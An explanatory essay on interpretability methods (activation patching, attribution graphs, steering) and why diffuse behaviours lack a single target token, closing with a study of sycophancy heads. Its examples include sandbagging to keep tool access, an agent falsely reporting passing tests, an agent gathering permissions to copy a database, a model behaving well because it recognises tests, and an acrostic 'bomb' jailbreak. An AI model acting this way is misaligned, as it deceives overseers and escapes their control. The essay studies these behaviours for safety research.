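# Mechanistic study of AI behaviours that no single output token decides

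## How circuit analysis uses a target token

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. One of their main methods for studying language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is circuit analysis. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think carries out some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or recalling the capital of a state. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To find a circuit, researchers usually pick one token the model produces, called the target token, and trace the score the model gave it back through the network to see which parts raised or lowered that score.

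Circuit analysis works well when one output token shows whether the behaviour occurred. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers are diffuse, meaning that no single output token decides them. A model that flatters its user or fails a test on purpose does so over many words, and whether it has done so can depend on the information available to it or on what it would have written in other circumstances. Studying diffuse behaviours with the same tools requires a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for the behaviour. The form a proxy measure must take depends on how the tools work.

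### From text to logits

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-word answer therefore takes at least 200 runs of the model, each producing its own set of logits.

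The residual stream connects the input to the logits. It consists of a running vector at each token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it using two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position distributes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and copies some of their information in proportion to the weights. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information within a single position, using a large bank of artificial neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and compares it with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results of these comparisons are the logits.

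Because the final vector is the sum of everything the components wrote, a logit is also a sum, apart from the rescaling, and a researcher can calculate how much each head and MLP layer contributed to it. Probabilities cannot be split this way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the rest of the network has done.

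### Mary or John

The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule for solving it is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

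To measure how well the model does this, Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Yet the probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because about half the probability went to words that were neither name. The logit difference leaves those words out. This is mostly an advantage, because a component that raises the logits of both names equally cancels out of the subtraction, and only the effects that favour one name over the other remain. The logit difference also gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities, since the softmax's divisor is the same for both. A difference of 4 means that the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John".

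Researchers then need a second prompt to compare with the first. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This one-word change makes "John" the right answer. Two prompts that differ only in what should switch the behaviour are called a contrast pair. The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt.

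The choice of prompt pair determines what the analysis can find. Both prompts are in English, call for a name, and offer the same two names in the same order, so any part of the model that handles these shared features behaves the same on both, and the comparison doesn't reveal it. Nanda states explicitly in *Attribution Patching* that this is intentional. The comparison can show how the model identifies the indirect object, but not how it recognised that the sentence needed one.

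### Activation patching

An activation is any value that the network computes on the way to its output, for instance what one attention head adds at one position. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs, to which one can attach some invented numbers:

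1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is +4.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The subtraction is still Mary minus John, but the model now favours John, and the result is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and this time overwrite one activation, say the output of a single attention head, with the value stored from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference comes out at +0.5.

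The raw change of 3.5 is hard to compare across prompts and models, so researchers divide it by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised logit difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here that is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result, so patching this head alone closed half the gap. Repeating the third run for every head, layer and position maps where the model represents the difference between the two prompts. When Nanda did this for the residual stream in GPT-2 small, the decisive information was at the second mention of the subject through the early layers, then moved to the last position in the sentence around layers 7 and 8.

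The experimenter uses the target token at the end of each run, when reading off the score. This score can mislead because it is based on the difference between two logits. If a patch simply damages the model so that it gives both names the same logit, the difference becomes 0 and the normalised score becomes 3/7, or 0.43, which looks like a sizeable contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend also looking at the two logits separately.

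Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean activation that was replaced, whereas copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Restoring a single head has no effect if the behaviour requires two heads together, and corrupting a single head has no effect if another head can produce the behaviour without it.

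Wang and colleagues built their circuit with a finer variant, path patching, which replaces the signal along a chosen route between two components. They began at the logits and worked backwards. They first found a handful of heads in the last layers that directly move the logit difference by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output. They named these name mover heads. Next they looked for what determines where the name movers attend, and found four heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Further back, other heads detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including one group that pushes against the right answer and another that takes over only when the name movers are disabled. According to Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, the circuit run alone falls 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it recovers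 87% of it. Each step of the analysis measured the change in the same quantity, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

### Attribution patching

Every patch costs a run of the model. That is affordable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but *AtP* (2024) puts the number of components one might want to test in a state-of-the-art model at billions or more. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces all those runs with an estimate. It treats the score as if it responded to each activation in a straight line:

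estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the score

The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise with a small increase in that activation, measured on the corrupted run. Activations are usually vectors, so the multiplication is done entry by entry and the results are summed. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Nanda estimates that this makes testing every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster.

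The method needs a single differentiable number because it uses a backward pass, which computes in one sweep how that number would change with each activation in the network. Two numbers would need two sweeps, or a rule for combining them into one. The number must also vary smoothly, as a logit difference does. A verdict such as "this reply is flattering" stays the same under small changes and then flips, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and therefore uninformative. Picking a word is a similar jump, so an ordinary gradient does not flow from a later word back through the choice of an earlier one. Plain activation patching needs only a number that researchers can compare before and after the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer continuous scores for exploratory work, because a yes-or-no measure misses every component that helps without flipping the verdict. Researchers can also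 combine several tokens into one smooth score, but this requires further choices.

The straight-line assumption makes the estimates less accurate, by an amount that depends on the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real patching for the five most influential components in each of several models. The typical error was 15 to 22% of the range of true effects on IOI, and 42 to 69% on factual recall. One attention head with a known part in the IOI circuit ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by the estimate. The paper's remedy adds a term for the curvature of the score, which takes one more backward pass. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead measures some components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the others. This cut the error in average effects on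 factual completion by 75 to 79%.

Both repairs improve the estimate without changing the choice of score. The first explains the log-probability of the correct next token, and the second explains the logit difference between the correct token and its rival. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) still described the normalised logit difference as standard practice.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

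Heads and neurons are awkward units of explanation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers instead train an auxiliary network to get features, which are units that each tend to fire for one concept. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. The auxiliary network turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, often 32 times as long or more, and is trained to reproduce some activation of the original model from that list. Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises having many non-zero entries. Each entry in the list is a feature, and people label it by reading the passages of text on which it fires most strongly.

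A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features write to all later layers as well as their own, with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, about 235 of those features were active at each token. The substitution is imperfect, and in a smaller 18-layer model, the version with transcoders chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of test prompts.

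To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling steps fixed at the values the original model computed. The direct influence of one feature on the next is then the first feature's activation times a connection weight. An attribution graph maps these influences from the input tokens, through the features, to a chosen output.

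Ameisen and colleagues use an acronym as their worked example. The prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues with "DAG", which is a single token. The analysis uses this target token in three ways. First, the graph ends at the target token, and tracing runs backwards from there to features that promote "DAG", then to features for each initial letter in its position, then to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Second, the token helps determine which parts of the graph are kept. A raw graph can have millions of connections, so a pruning step ranks nodes and connections by their influence on the output logits. It typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Third, the token helps to test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether later features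 and the output logits changed as the graph predicted.

These tools can in principle trace any behaviour that is, in Hanna and colleagues' words, "expressible as a single next-token prediction". By default, their software starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set makes up 95% of the probability. It can also start from other functions of the logits, such as the difference between two of them.

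A clean target token does not guarantee a useful graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year World War II ended, with three lettered options, and traced its answer, "B". The graph led back to a feature that fires on text following "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper that applies the method to a range of behaviours, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts.

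### Probes and steering

Two other tools depend less on the output. One is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. It often finds a direction, a vector in activation space that represents the property. A probe needs labelled examples but no target token. However, Tigges and colleagues note that it can pick up information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses.

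Steering tests whether a direction or feature inside the model causes a behaviour. The experimenter strengthens or weakens it while the model is generating text and observes how the behaviour changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They could tell from that one word that the intervention had worked. Steering can also be applied while the model writes whole paragraphs, but then someone has to read them and judge whether the behaviour changed.

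### Four behaviours without a Mary and a John

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or useful. For example, a user might show the model a business plan and say that she has already quit her job to pursue it. The model praises the plan warmly, though it would have criticised the same plan in detail if a stranger had written it. No single word makes the reply sycophantic, and its worst fault may be that it omits a warning.

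Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Suppose a model is told that any system scoring above 50% on a chemistry test will lose access to certain tools, and it then selects wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Each wrong answer is a single token with a logit that circuit analysis can target. A model with no knowledge of chemistry might produce exactly the same tokens, and the two models would differ in what they were able to answer.

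Latent planning means settling on something internally before writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". That word is the obvious target token, but it doesn't show planning by itself, because the model could also have produced it by improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

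Strategic deception is misleading someone on purpose to get something. For example, a coding agent whose tests have failed reports that they all passed, because a failure would end the project it was told to complete. An agent that had misread the test log would write the same sentence. In IOI, the experimenter can choose which logits to subtract, "Mary" minus "John", before running the model. It is hard to say which two tokens to subtract for the praised business plan. For the false test report, the logit of "passed" is easy to read, but it would be high both in the deceptive agent and in the one that misread the log.

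## Why research favours behaviours that one token decides

Most published circuit analyses, like the one of "Mary" and "John", study behaviours that one token decides. In an appendix to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) writes that, to the best of Sun's knowledge, almost all mechanistic interpretability literature deals with tasks that need only one token of output. This is one researcher's impression rather than a count, but later papers fit it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes an arithmetic task in which every number, including the result, must be a single token, and cites three earlier papers for the restriction. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) proposes a way to find circuits without gradients and leaves effects beyond the final token to future work. Some reasons for this preference come from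 the methods themselves, and others from habits that developed around them.

### What a single token makes easy

When a behaviour has a target token, patching compares that token's logit or the difference between two logits. For a flattering reply, researchers have to devise a metric, which must be smooth for attribution patching to work. Earlier work that Sun cites found that circuits can be highly sensitive to the choice of metric. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference and concede that no choice is perfect, since "the metric defines the task".

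Contrast pairs are also easy to produce in bulk when the answer is one word. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI sentences, and about 75,000 arithmetic questions by putting the pairs of one- and two-digit numbers into six phrasings. Each example comes with a fixed corrupted version. Swapping one name for another usually leaves the sentence the same length, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. However, if the corrupted sentence contains a randomly chosen name, the analysis explains how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

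It is much less clear what to pair with the business plan that the model praised too warmly. The corrupted prompt could contain a worse plan, the same plan from a stranger, or the same plan with a request for frank criticism, and each would isolate something different. Sun met a version of this problem when studying answers that a model reasons out step by step, where there may be no second prompt with a different correct answer. Sun compared the model's reply with a run in which padding tokens replaced it. This finds components that matter for producing that reply rather than no reply at all, so it is a much broader test than a name swap.

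Behaviours that one token decides also take less computation to study. Sun counts over 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and over 1.5 million in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Patching every connection in the smaller model on 1,000 prompts would take 79 million runs if each score required one run. If each score required a 200-token reply, it would take about 16 billion runs, and someone would have to grade 79 million replies. The model may also write a different reply each time, so one sample per patch might not be enough. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs, but it relies on gradients, which can't pass through the steps where the model picks a word. Sun's two methods for scoring several tokens, next-token and joint-token patching, either assume that the earlier words were the expected ones or need approximations.

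A known answer also lets researchers check their work. Mueller and colleagues first confirm that a model can do a task, and then measure how much of its preference for the right answer a proposed circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. For IOI, the researchers also trained a model to contain a circuit they had specified in advance, to test whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for this test on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. A random ranking scored 0.44, and the best method listed scored 0.81. Flattery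 has no comparable known circuit. A researcher who trains a model to flatter will know that it flatters, but not which components are responsible.

Once a task has templates, contrast pairs and published results, researchers tend to reuse it. MIB's circuit-finding track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and multiple-choice science questions from grade school. All four end in a single token. Mueller and colleagues picked IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because they had not. They warn in a footnote that returning to the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods improve on those tasks and perhaps nowhere else. The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, a competition open to the whole field, then scored eight circuit-finding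 methods from three teams on the same tasks with the same logit difference, so it had no task suited to a method designed to explain whole paragraphs. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses these four tasks.

For a long time, models also did little else that researchers could study. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got 92% of the IOI sentences right, but only 6% of the colour questions and none of the addition problems. A model with such limited abilities cannot sandbag on a chemistry test. Newer models can do far more, but researchers still sometimes restrict their answers to one word. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and added "Answer in one word." They used the same instruction when they asked another model, which its developers had trained to recommend chocolate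 inappropriately, for the best soup ingredient, and it answered "Chocolate". The instruction creates a target token but removes whatever else the model would have written.

### How a behaviour can lack a target token

Behaviours lack a target token for different reasons, and the reason affects what kind of proxy measure could work.

A behaviour may be spread over many tokens. A model summarising an election debate can favour one candidate through a dozen small choices of adjective, order and emphasis, none of which would look odd by itself. A score for any one word would capture only a small part of the slant, mixed with everything else that influenced that word.

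A model can also word a single decision in many ways. If it tells a student that her proof is wrong, it might begin with "Unfortunately", "Check" or "Step". Tracing "Unfortunately" back through the network would partly explain why the model rejected the proof and partly why it opened gently, but the resulting graph would not separate the two explanations.

An omission leaves no output token to score. Suppose a model explains how to take a medicine and gets the dose right, but does not mention that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol. A researcher who wants to score the missing warning has to decide where in the reply it should have come and how it would have started.

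A reader who knew enough could find the slant, the rejection or the missing warning in the transcript. Other behaviours depend on facts that the transcript does not contain. If a model gives an essay a B, the grade can serve as the target token, but whether it is biased depends on what the model would have given the same essay under a different name. An attribution graph for "B" would explain the grade, but the name might play only a small part in it, or one that nobody would notice without a second essay to compare.

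Belief and intent raise a similar difficulty. The false test report could be a lie or a misreading of the log, and its words, and even the probability of each word, could be the same in both cases.

Finally, the behaviour may extend over many turns. An agent that looks after a company's servers asks for one permission on Monday and another on Wednesday, each for a sensible reason, and by Friday it has enough access to copy the customer database. No single request is an attempt to gain excessive access, so a measure of this behaviour would have to cover the whole week, including what the agent did with the permissions.

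These difficulties often occur together. An agent that deliberately does poor research over several days combines nearly all of them.

### Refusal as a borderline case

Developers train chat models to refuse in a few standard ways, although a refusal could be worded in as many ways as any other decision. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues treat the opening "I" as a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. If compliant replies tend to begin with "Sure", a researcher can subtract the logit for "Sure" from the logit for "I" and use the IOI methods almost unchanged.

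Refusal was also an early success for explaining behaviour through directions in a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Researchers can test this claim by removing the direction and checking whether the model then complies with harmful requests.

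When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, the graph for the "I" that opened its reply was easy to follow. The words "make" and "bomb" activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activated features for harmful requests and then refusals, which promoted "I".

A second prompt contained an odd phrase whose initial letters spelled "bomb", and an instruction to put the letters together and explain at once how to make one. The model's first token was "BOMB", so a first-token measure would count the response as compliance. But after one sentence of partial instructions, the model began the next with "However" and refused. Refusal had been possible throughout the sentence of instructions, though its probability rose and fell. After "To make a bomb," the model had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and refusing.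 One word later, about 30% of its continuations backed out in some way. Once it had named the first ingredient, it nearly always continued to the end of the clause or sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced "However". Features for harmful requests promoted it together with features for the start of a new sentence, which suggests that the model was more likely to change course at a sentence break. Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" because they promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I". In a graph for "However", some features that promote refusal therefore appear to oppose it, so the sign of a feature's contribution depends on which refusing word the researcher picked.

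The opening "I" can also begin more than one kind of answer. When asked to name in one word the sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku again began with "I apologize", because it had no record of such a person. The features behind this answer respond to unfamiliar names and to questions the model cannot answer. A score based on "I" does not separate this admission of ignorance from a refusal to help build a weapon.

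The refusal mechanism looks more complicated over a wider set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fell loosely into several groups, and they point to other work that describes the geometry of refusal as a cone of directions. This is consistent with the finding that removing one direction can stop a model from refusing, since one intervention can disable a mechanism with many parts.

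### What attribution graphs leave out

The disguised request also raised the question of why the model did not refuse as soon as it had written "BOMB". The attribution graphs for the next few words showed copying and ordinary grammar, with no strong path towards refusing. They could not show why the refusal features were inactive, because the graphs are built from active features.

Lindsey and colleagues had to work out by comparison why the model did not refuse immediately. In the plain request, features for making a bomb had led to the refusal. After "BOMB" those features were missing, although more general features for bombs and for how-to requests were active. They guessed that the model had not yet connected the two, and tested this by switching on a "make a bomb" feature at that word. The model could then refuse immediately. Researchers can therefore investigate why a model failed to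 do something, but here they needed a second prompt on which the model had done it, and a hypothesis that did not come from the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues name this as one of several situations in which their method gives little insight. Another is reasoning that runs over sentences or paragraphs, where it is often unclear which token to trace. They had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and they expect longer prompts to produce more complicated graphs in any case. Long chains of internal steps are difficult because each step loses some information and the losses compound. The transcoder may have learned no features for obscure names or disguised language, in which case uninterpretable error nodes fill the graph. When the model copies a word from earlier in the text, the graph shows only a link from the word to its copy.

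Several of these problems would apply to the coding agent that falsely reports passing tests. Its prompt might contain thousands of tokens of code and logs, its reasoning might run to pages, and part of the question would be why it did not report the failure. For related reasons, Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about using their method to rule out deception.

### Looking under the lamp, or starting with simple cases

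One reading of this record is that researchers have studied the behaviours that are easiest to study rather than those that matter most. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, came close to this view of its own past work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It was disappointed with the progress of that programme and found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning.

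The team's main example of wasted effort is its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, a common kind of auxiliary network for finding features. The team had measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the model's activations, which taught it little about whether they were useful. It learned more by trying them on practical problems. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a concrete problem on today's models whose solution would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe, and trying the simplest methods first.

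Its main example is a diffuse behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned conduct and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Anthropic researchers computed a direction from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as the model ran. The rate of misaligned conduct rose to about 8%. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, stressed how crude the method was and how little the long effort to understand models almost completely had contributed to it. The researchers could count how often the model misbehaved, so they did not need a target token or a circuit. They did need some assurance that the steering had reduced the model's awareness of being tested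 and had not simply disrupted its good behaviour. Google DeepMind describes checking this as a core difficulty of such work.

Simple tasks are also worth studying. A method that fails on IOI, where researchers know the right answer and a good deal about how the model finds it, is unlikely to be trustworthy on deception. Simple tasks have also produced unwelcome results that would have been hard to establish otherwise. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's ordinary neurons for locating a known concept inside a model. Sun found that Gemma 2 2B uses noticeably different circuits for addition depending on whether the longer number comes first or second, and that swapping the order changed its accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. Simple tasks also still raise unsolved problems. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability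 of Language Models* reports that a circuit found on one task alone did not reproduce the model's behaviour on a second task, while a circuit found on a mixture of the two reproduced both. If the choice of prompts matters this much for tasks with a single correct word, it will cause at least as much trouble for flattery.

Simple findings are sometimes useful elsewhere. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, a behaviour that one token decides. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits their discovery with improvements to state space models, an alternative to the architecture most language models use.

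Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest defence of detailed reverse engineering in his personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may when a model is scheming. He compares it to replacing scattered print statements with a proper debugger. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a technique that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. As evidence of progress, he cites the 2022 IOI circuit, which left the MLP layers unexplained and whose attention heads each have 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to have sparse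 circuits instead of taking apart an existing one. Still, returning to familiar tasks lets researchers compare a result from 2025 with one from 2022.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because no person could keep all the detail in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter added that, in practice, partial explanations are made less reliable by backup components and by components that push against the right answer, and the IOI circuit contains both. If the aim is only to give better answers than simpler methods do, it differs little from that of the pragmatic programme.

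The argument for simple cases justifies testing a method on IOI before using it on deception, but it doesn't justify stopping there. Four years after the IOI paper, many papers that introduce new methods still report results only on tasks of that kind. The Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that researchers don't need to understand simple behaviours completely before studying harder ones.

Some interpretability researchers instead choose projects by whether the problem is visible in what the model writes. If people can recognise a bad behaviour, they can collect examples and train the model out of it, which usually works better than a method based on the model's internals. Interpretability has more to offer when the output is not enough, for example in telling a model that fails a test on purpose from one that lacks the ability. This criterion ignores the number of tokens, so it favours studying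 a one-word lie over a page of flattery, which readers can recognise. It seems a good guide to where interpretability will eventually be most useful. Visible behaviours have an advantage for developing the methods, though, because a researcher who thinks she has found the cause of flattery inside a model can check it against replies that anyone can read.

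## Sycophancy turned into a multiple-choice answer

The flattering reply to the business plan has no obvious pair of tokens to subtract. Researchers can create such a pair by testing for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions that have a known answer. If a model answers a chemistry question correctly, then changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, the change shows up in a single letter. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used such questions to find attention heads that carry the user's opinion towards the answer. They call switching to the user's wrong answer sycophantic agreement. It is a narrow form of sycophancy, because the model has to abandon an answer it had right.

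### Three prompts and an open bracket

Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 four-option questions on science, medicine and engineering from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. They left out mathematics, where a model has to compute the answer and probably uses different mechanisms. Each question came in three versions:

- The plain prompt contains only the question and its options. In their example the correct answer is (D), helium, and the model chooses it.
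- The deceptive prompt adds a wrong opinion from the user, "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen. The model now answers (B).
- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion. It exchanges the letters of the two options and leaves their text in place, so that helium becomes (B). The model again answers (B), this time correctly.

The researchers also start the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", a technique called prefilling. This leaves the model little to do but name a letter, so the target token is the next one, and the score is the logit for (D) minus the logit for (B).

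The label-swapped prompt is a control. Comparing the plain and deceptive runs picks out every component that behaves differently when the answer changes from (D) to (B). Some of these may carry the user's opinion, but others just retrieve the letter the model is about to give, so they would differ whenever the answer changed. In the label-swapped run, the answer changes in the same way with no opinion present. A head that matters only in the deceptive run is therefore a better candidate for the source of the sycophancy than one that also matters in the label-swapped run, which is probably part of ordinary question answering.

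Different contrasts can lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time and found that their effects on sycophancy correlated with their effects on lying, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.93 in three models. Chen and colleagues object that the heads were found by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they probably respond to whether a statement is true. If so, their effect on lying is unsurprising.

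Chen and colleagues used only questions that passed four screens. The model had to answer correctly, keep choosing the right option whenever the letters were swapped, do the same whenever the options' text was swapped and the letters stayed in place, and then prefer a wrong answer when the user suggested it. The second and third screens exclude questions on which the model picks a memorised letter without reading the options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on which they report most of their results, gave way on 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens. When several wrong opinions worked, the researchers used the one that shifted the logits most. This selects the cases in which the model is most suggestible, which helps in finding a mechanism but makes the percentages below poor estimates of how much sycophancy an ordinary user would meet.

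The screens also do not measure how confident the model was. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be evidence, so a changed answer may be a reasonable update. A model that barely preferred helium would have some reason to switch when someone else said hydrogen, and the question would still pass all four screens. The opinions in these experiments are always wrong, so the results do not show whether disabling the heads would also make a model ignore users who rightly correct it.

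### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into logits as if that layer were the last. In Llama, the four letters each stayed near 25% through layer 16. From layer 17, the probability rose sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the deceptive run. This shows where the answer becomes readable, but the logit lens misses information that is not yet in the form of an output token.

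They then copied the residual stream at the last position from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and used the normalised logit difference to measure how far the original answer returned. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. In the deceptive run, the original answer began to return at about layer 12. So between about layer 12 and layer 17, the last position holds something that will push the model towards the user's answer, although no answer is readable there yet.

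Patching single heads gave the same division. From layer 17 on, heads' effects in the deceptive run and the label-swapped run had a correlation of 0.85, compared with only 0.26 in earlier layers. Some of the earlier heads had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads and the late ones answer retrieval heads. Probes supported the distinction. In the deceptive run, a probe could decode the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads' output much better than the correct answer. Probes on the retrieval heads could decode whichever answer the model was about to give.

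Patching a head from the plain run removes only the opinion's effect on that head. Ablation is closer to what a developer might do to make a model less sycophantic, because it sets the head's whole output to zero, which also removes any unrelated function the head serves. In Llama, patching four heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% (guaranteed by the screening) to 13.5%. Ablating a small set of heads also removed most of the sycophancy, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions.

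The same two stages appear in Mistral-7B-Instruct and in Google's Gemma-2-9B, but there the opinion is spread over more heads:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of answer retrieval | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Sycophantic answers left after patching the top heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) |
| Largest gain in accuracy on deceptive prompts from ablating one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
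| Largest loss of accuracy on plain prompts from ablating one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

The order of the two stages therefore seems fairly general, at least for models of this size, but the finding that the mechanism is confined to a few attention heads applies mainly to Llama.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the heads in Llama's base model, the version before it is trained to act as an assistant. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. Assistant training left the late heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early ones, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the normalised scale. It seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The prompts for this comparison stated "The answer is (B)" without "I believe", because "I" has no settled referent for a base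 model. The two versions may therefore share a tendency to adopt an answer found in the prompt, which is not quite the same as deferring to a person.

### Ruling out simple copying

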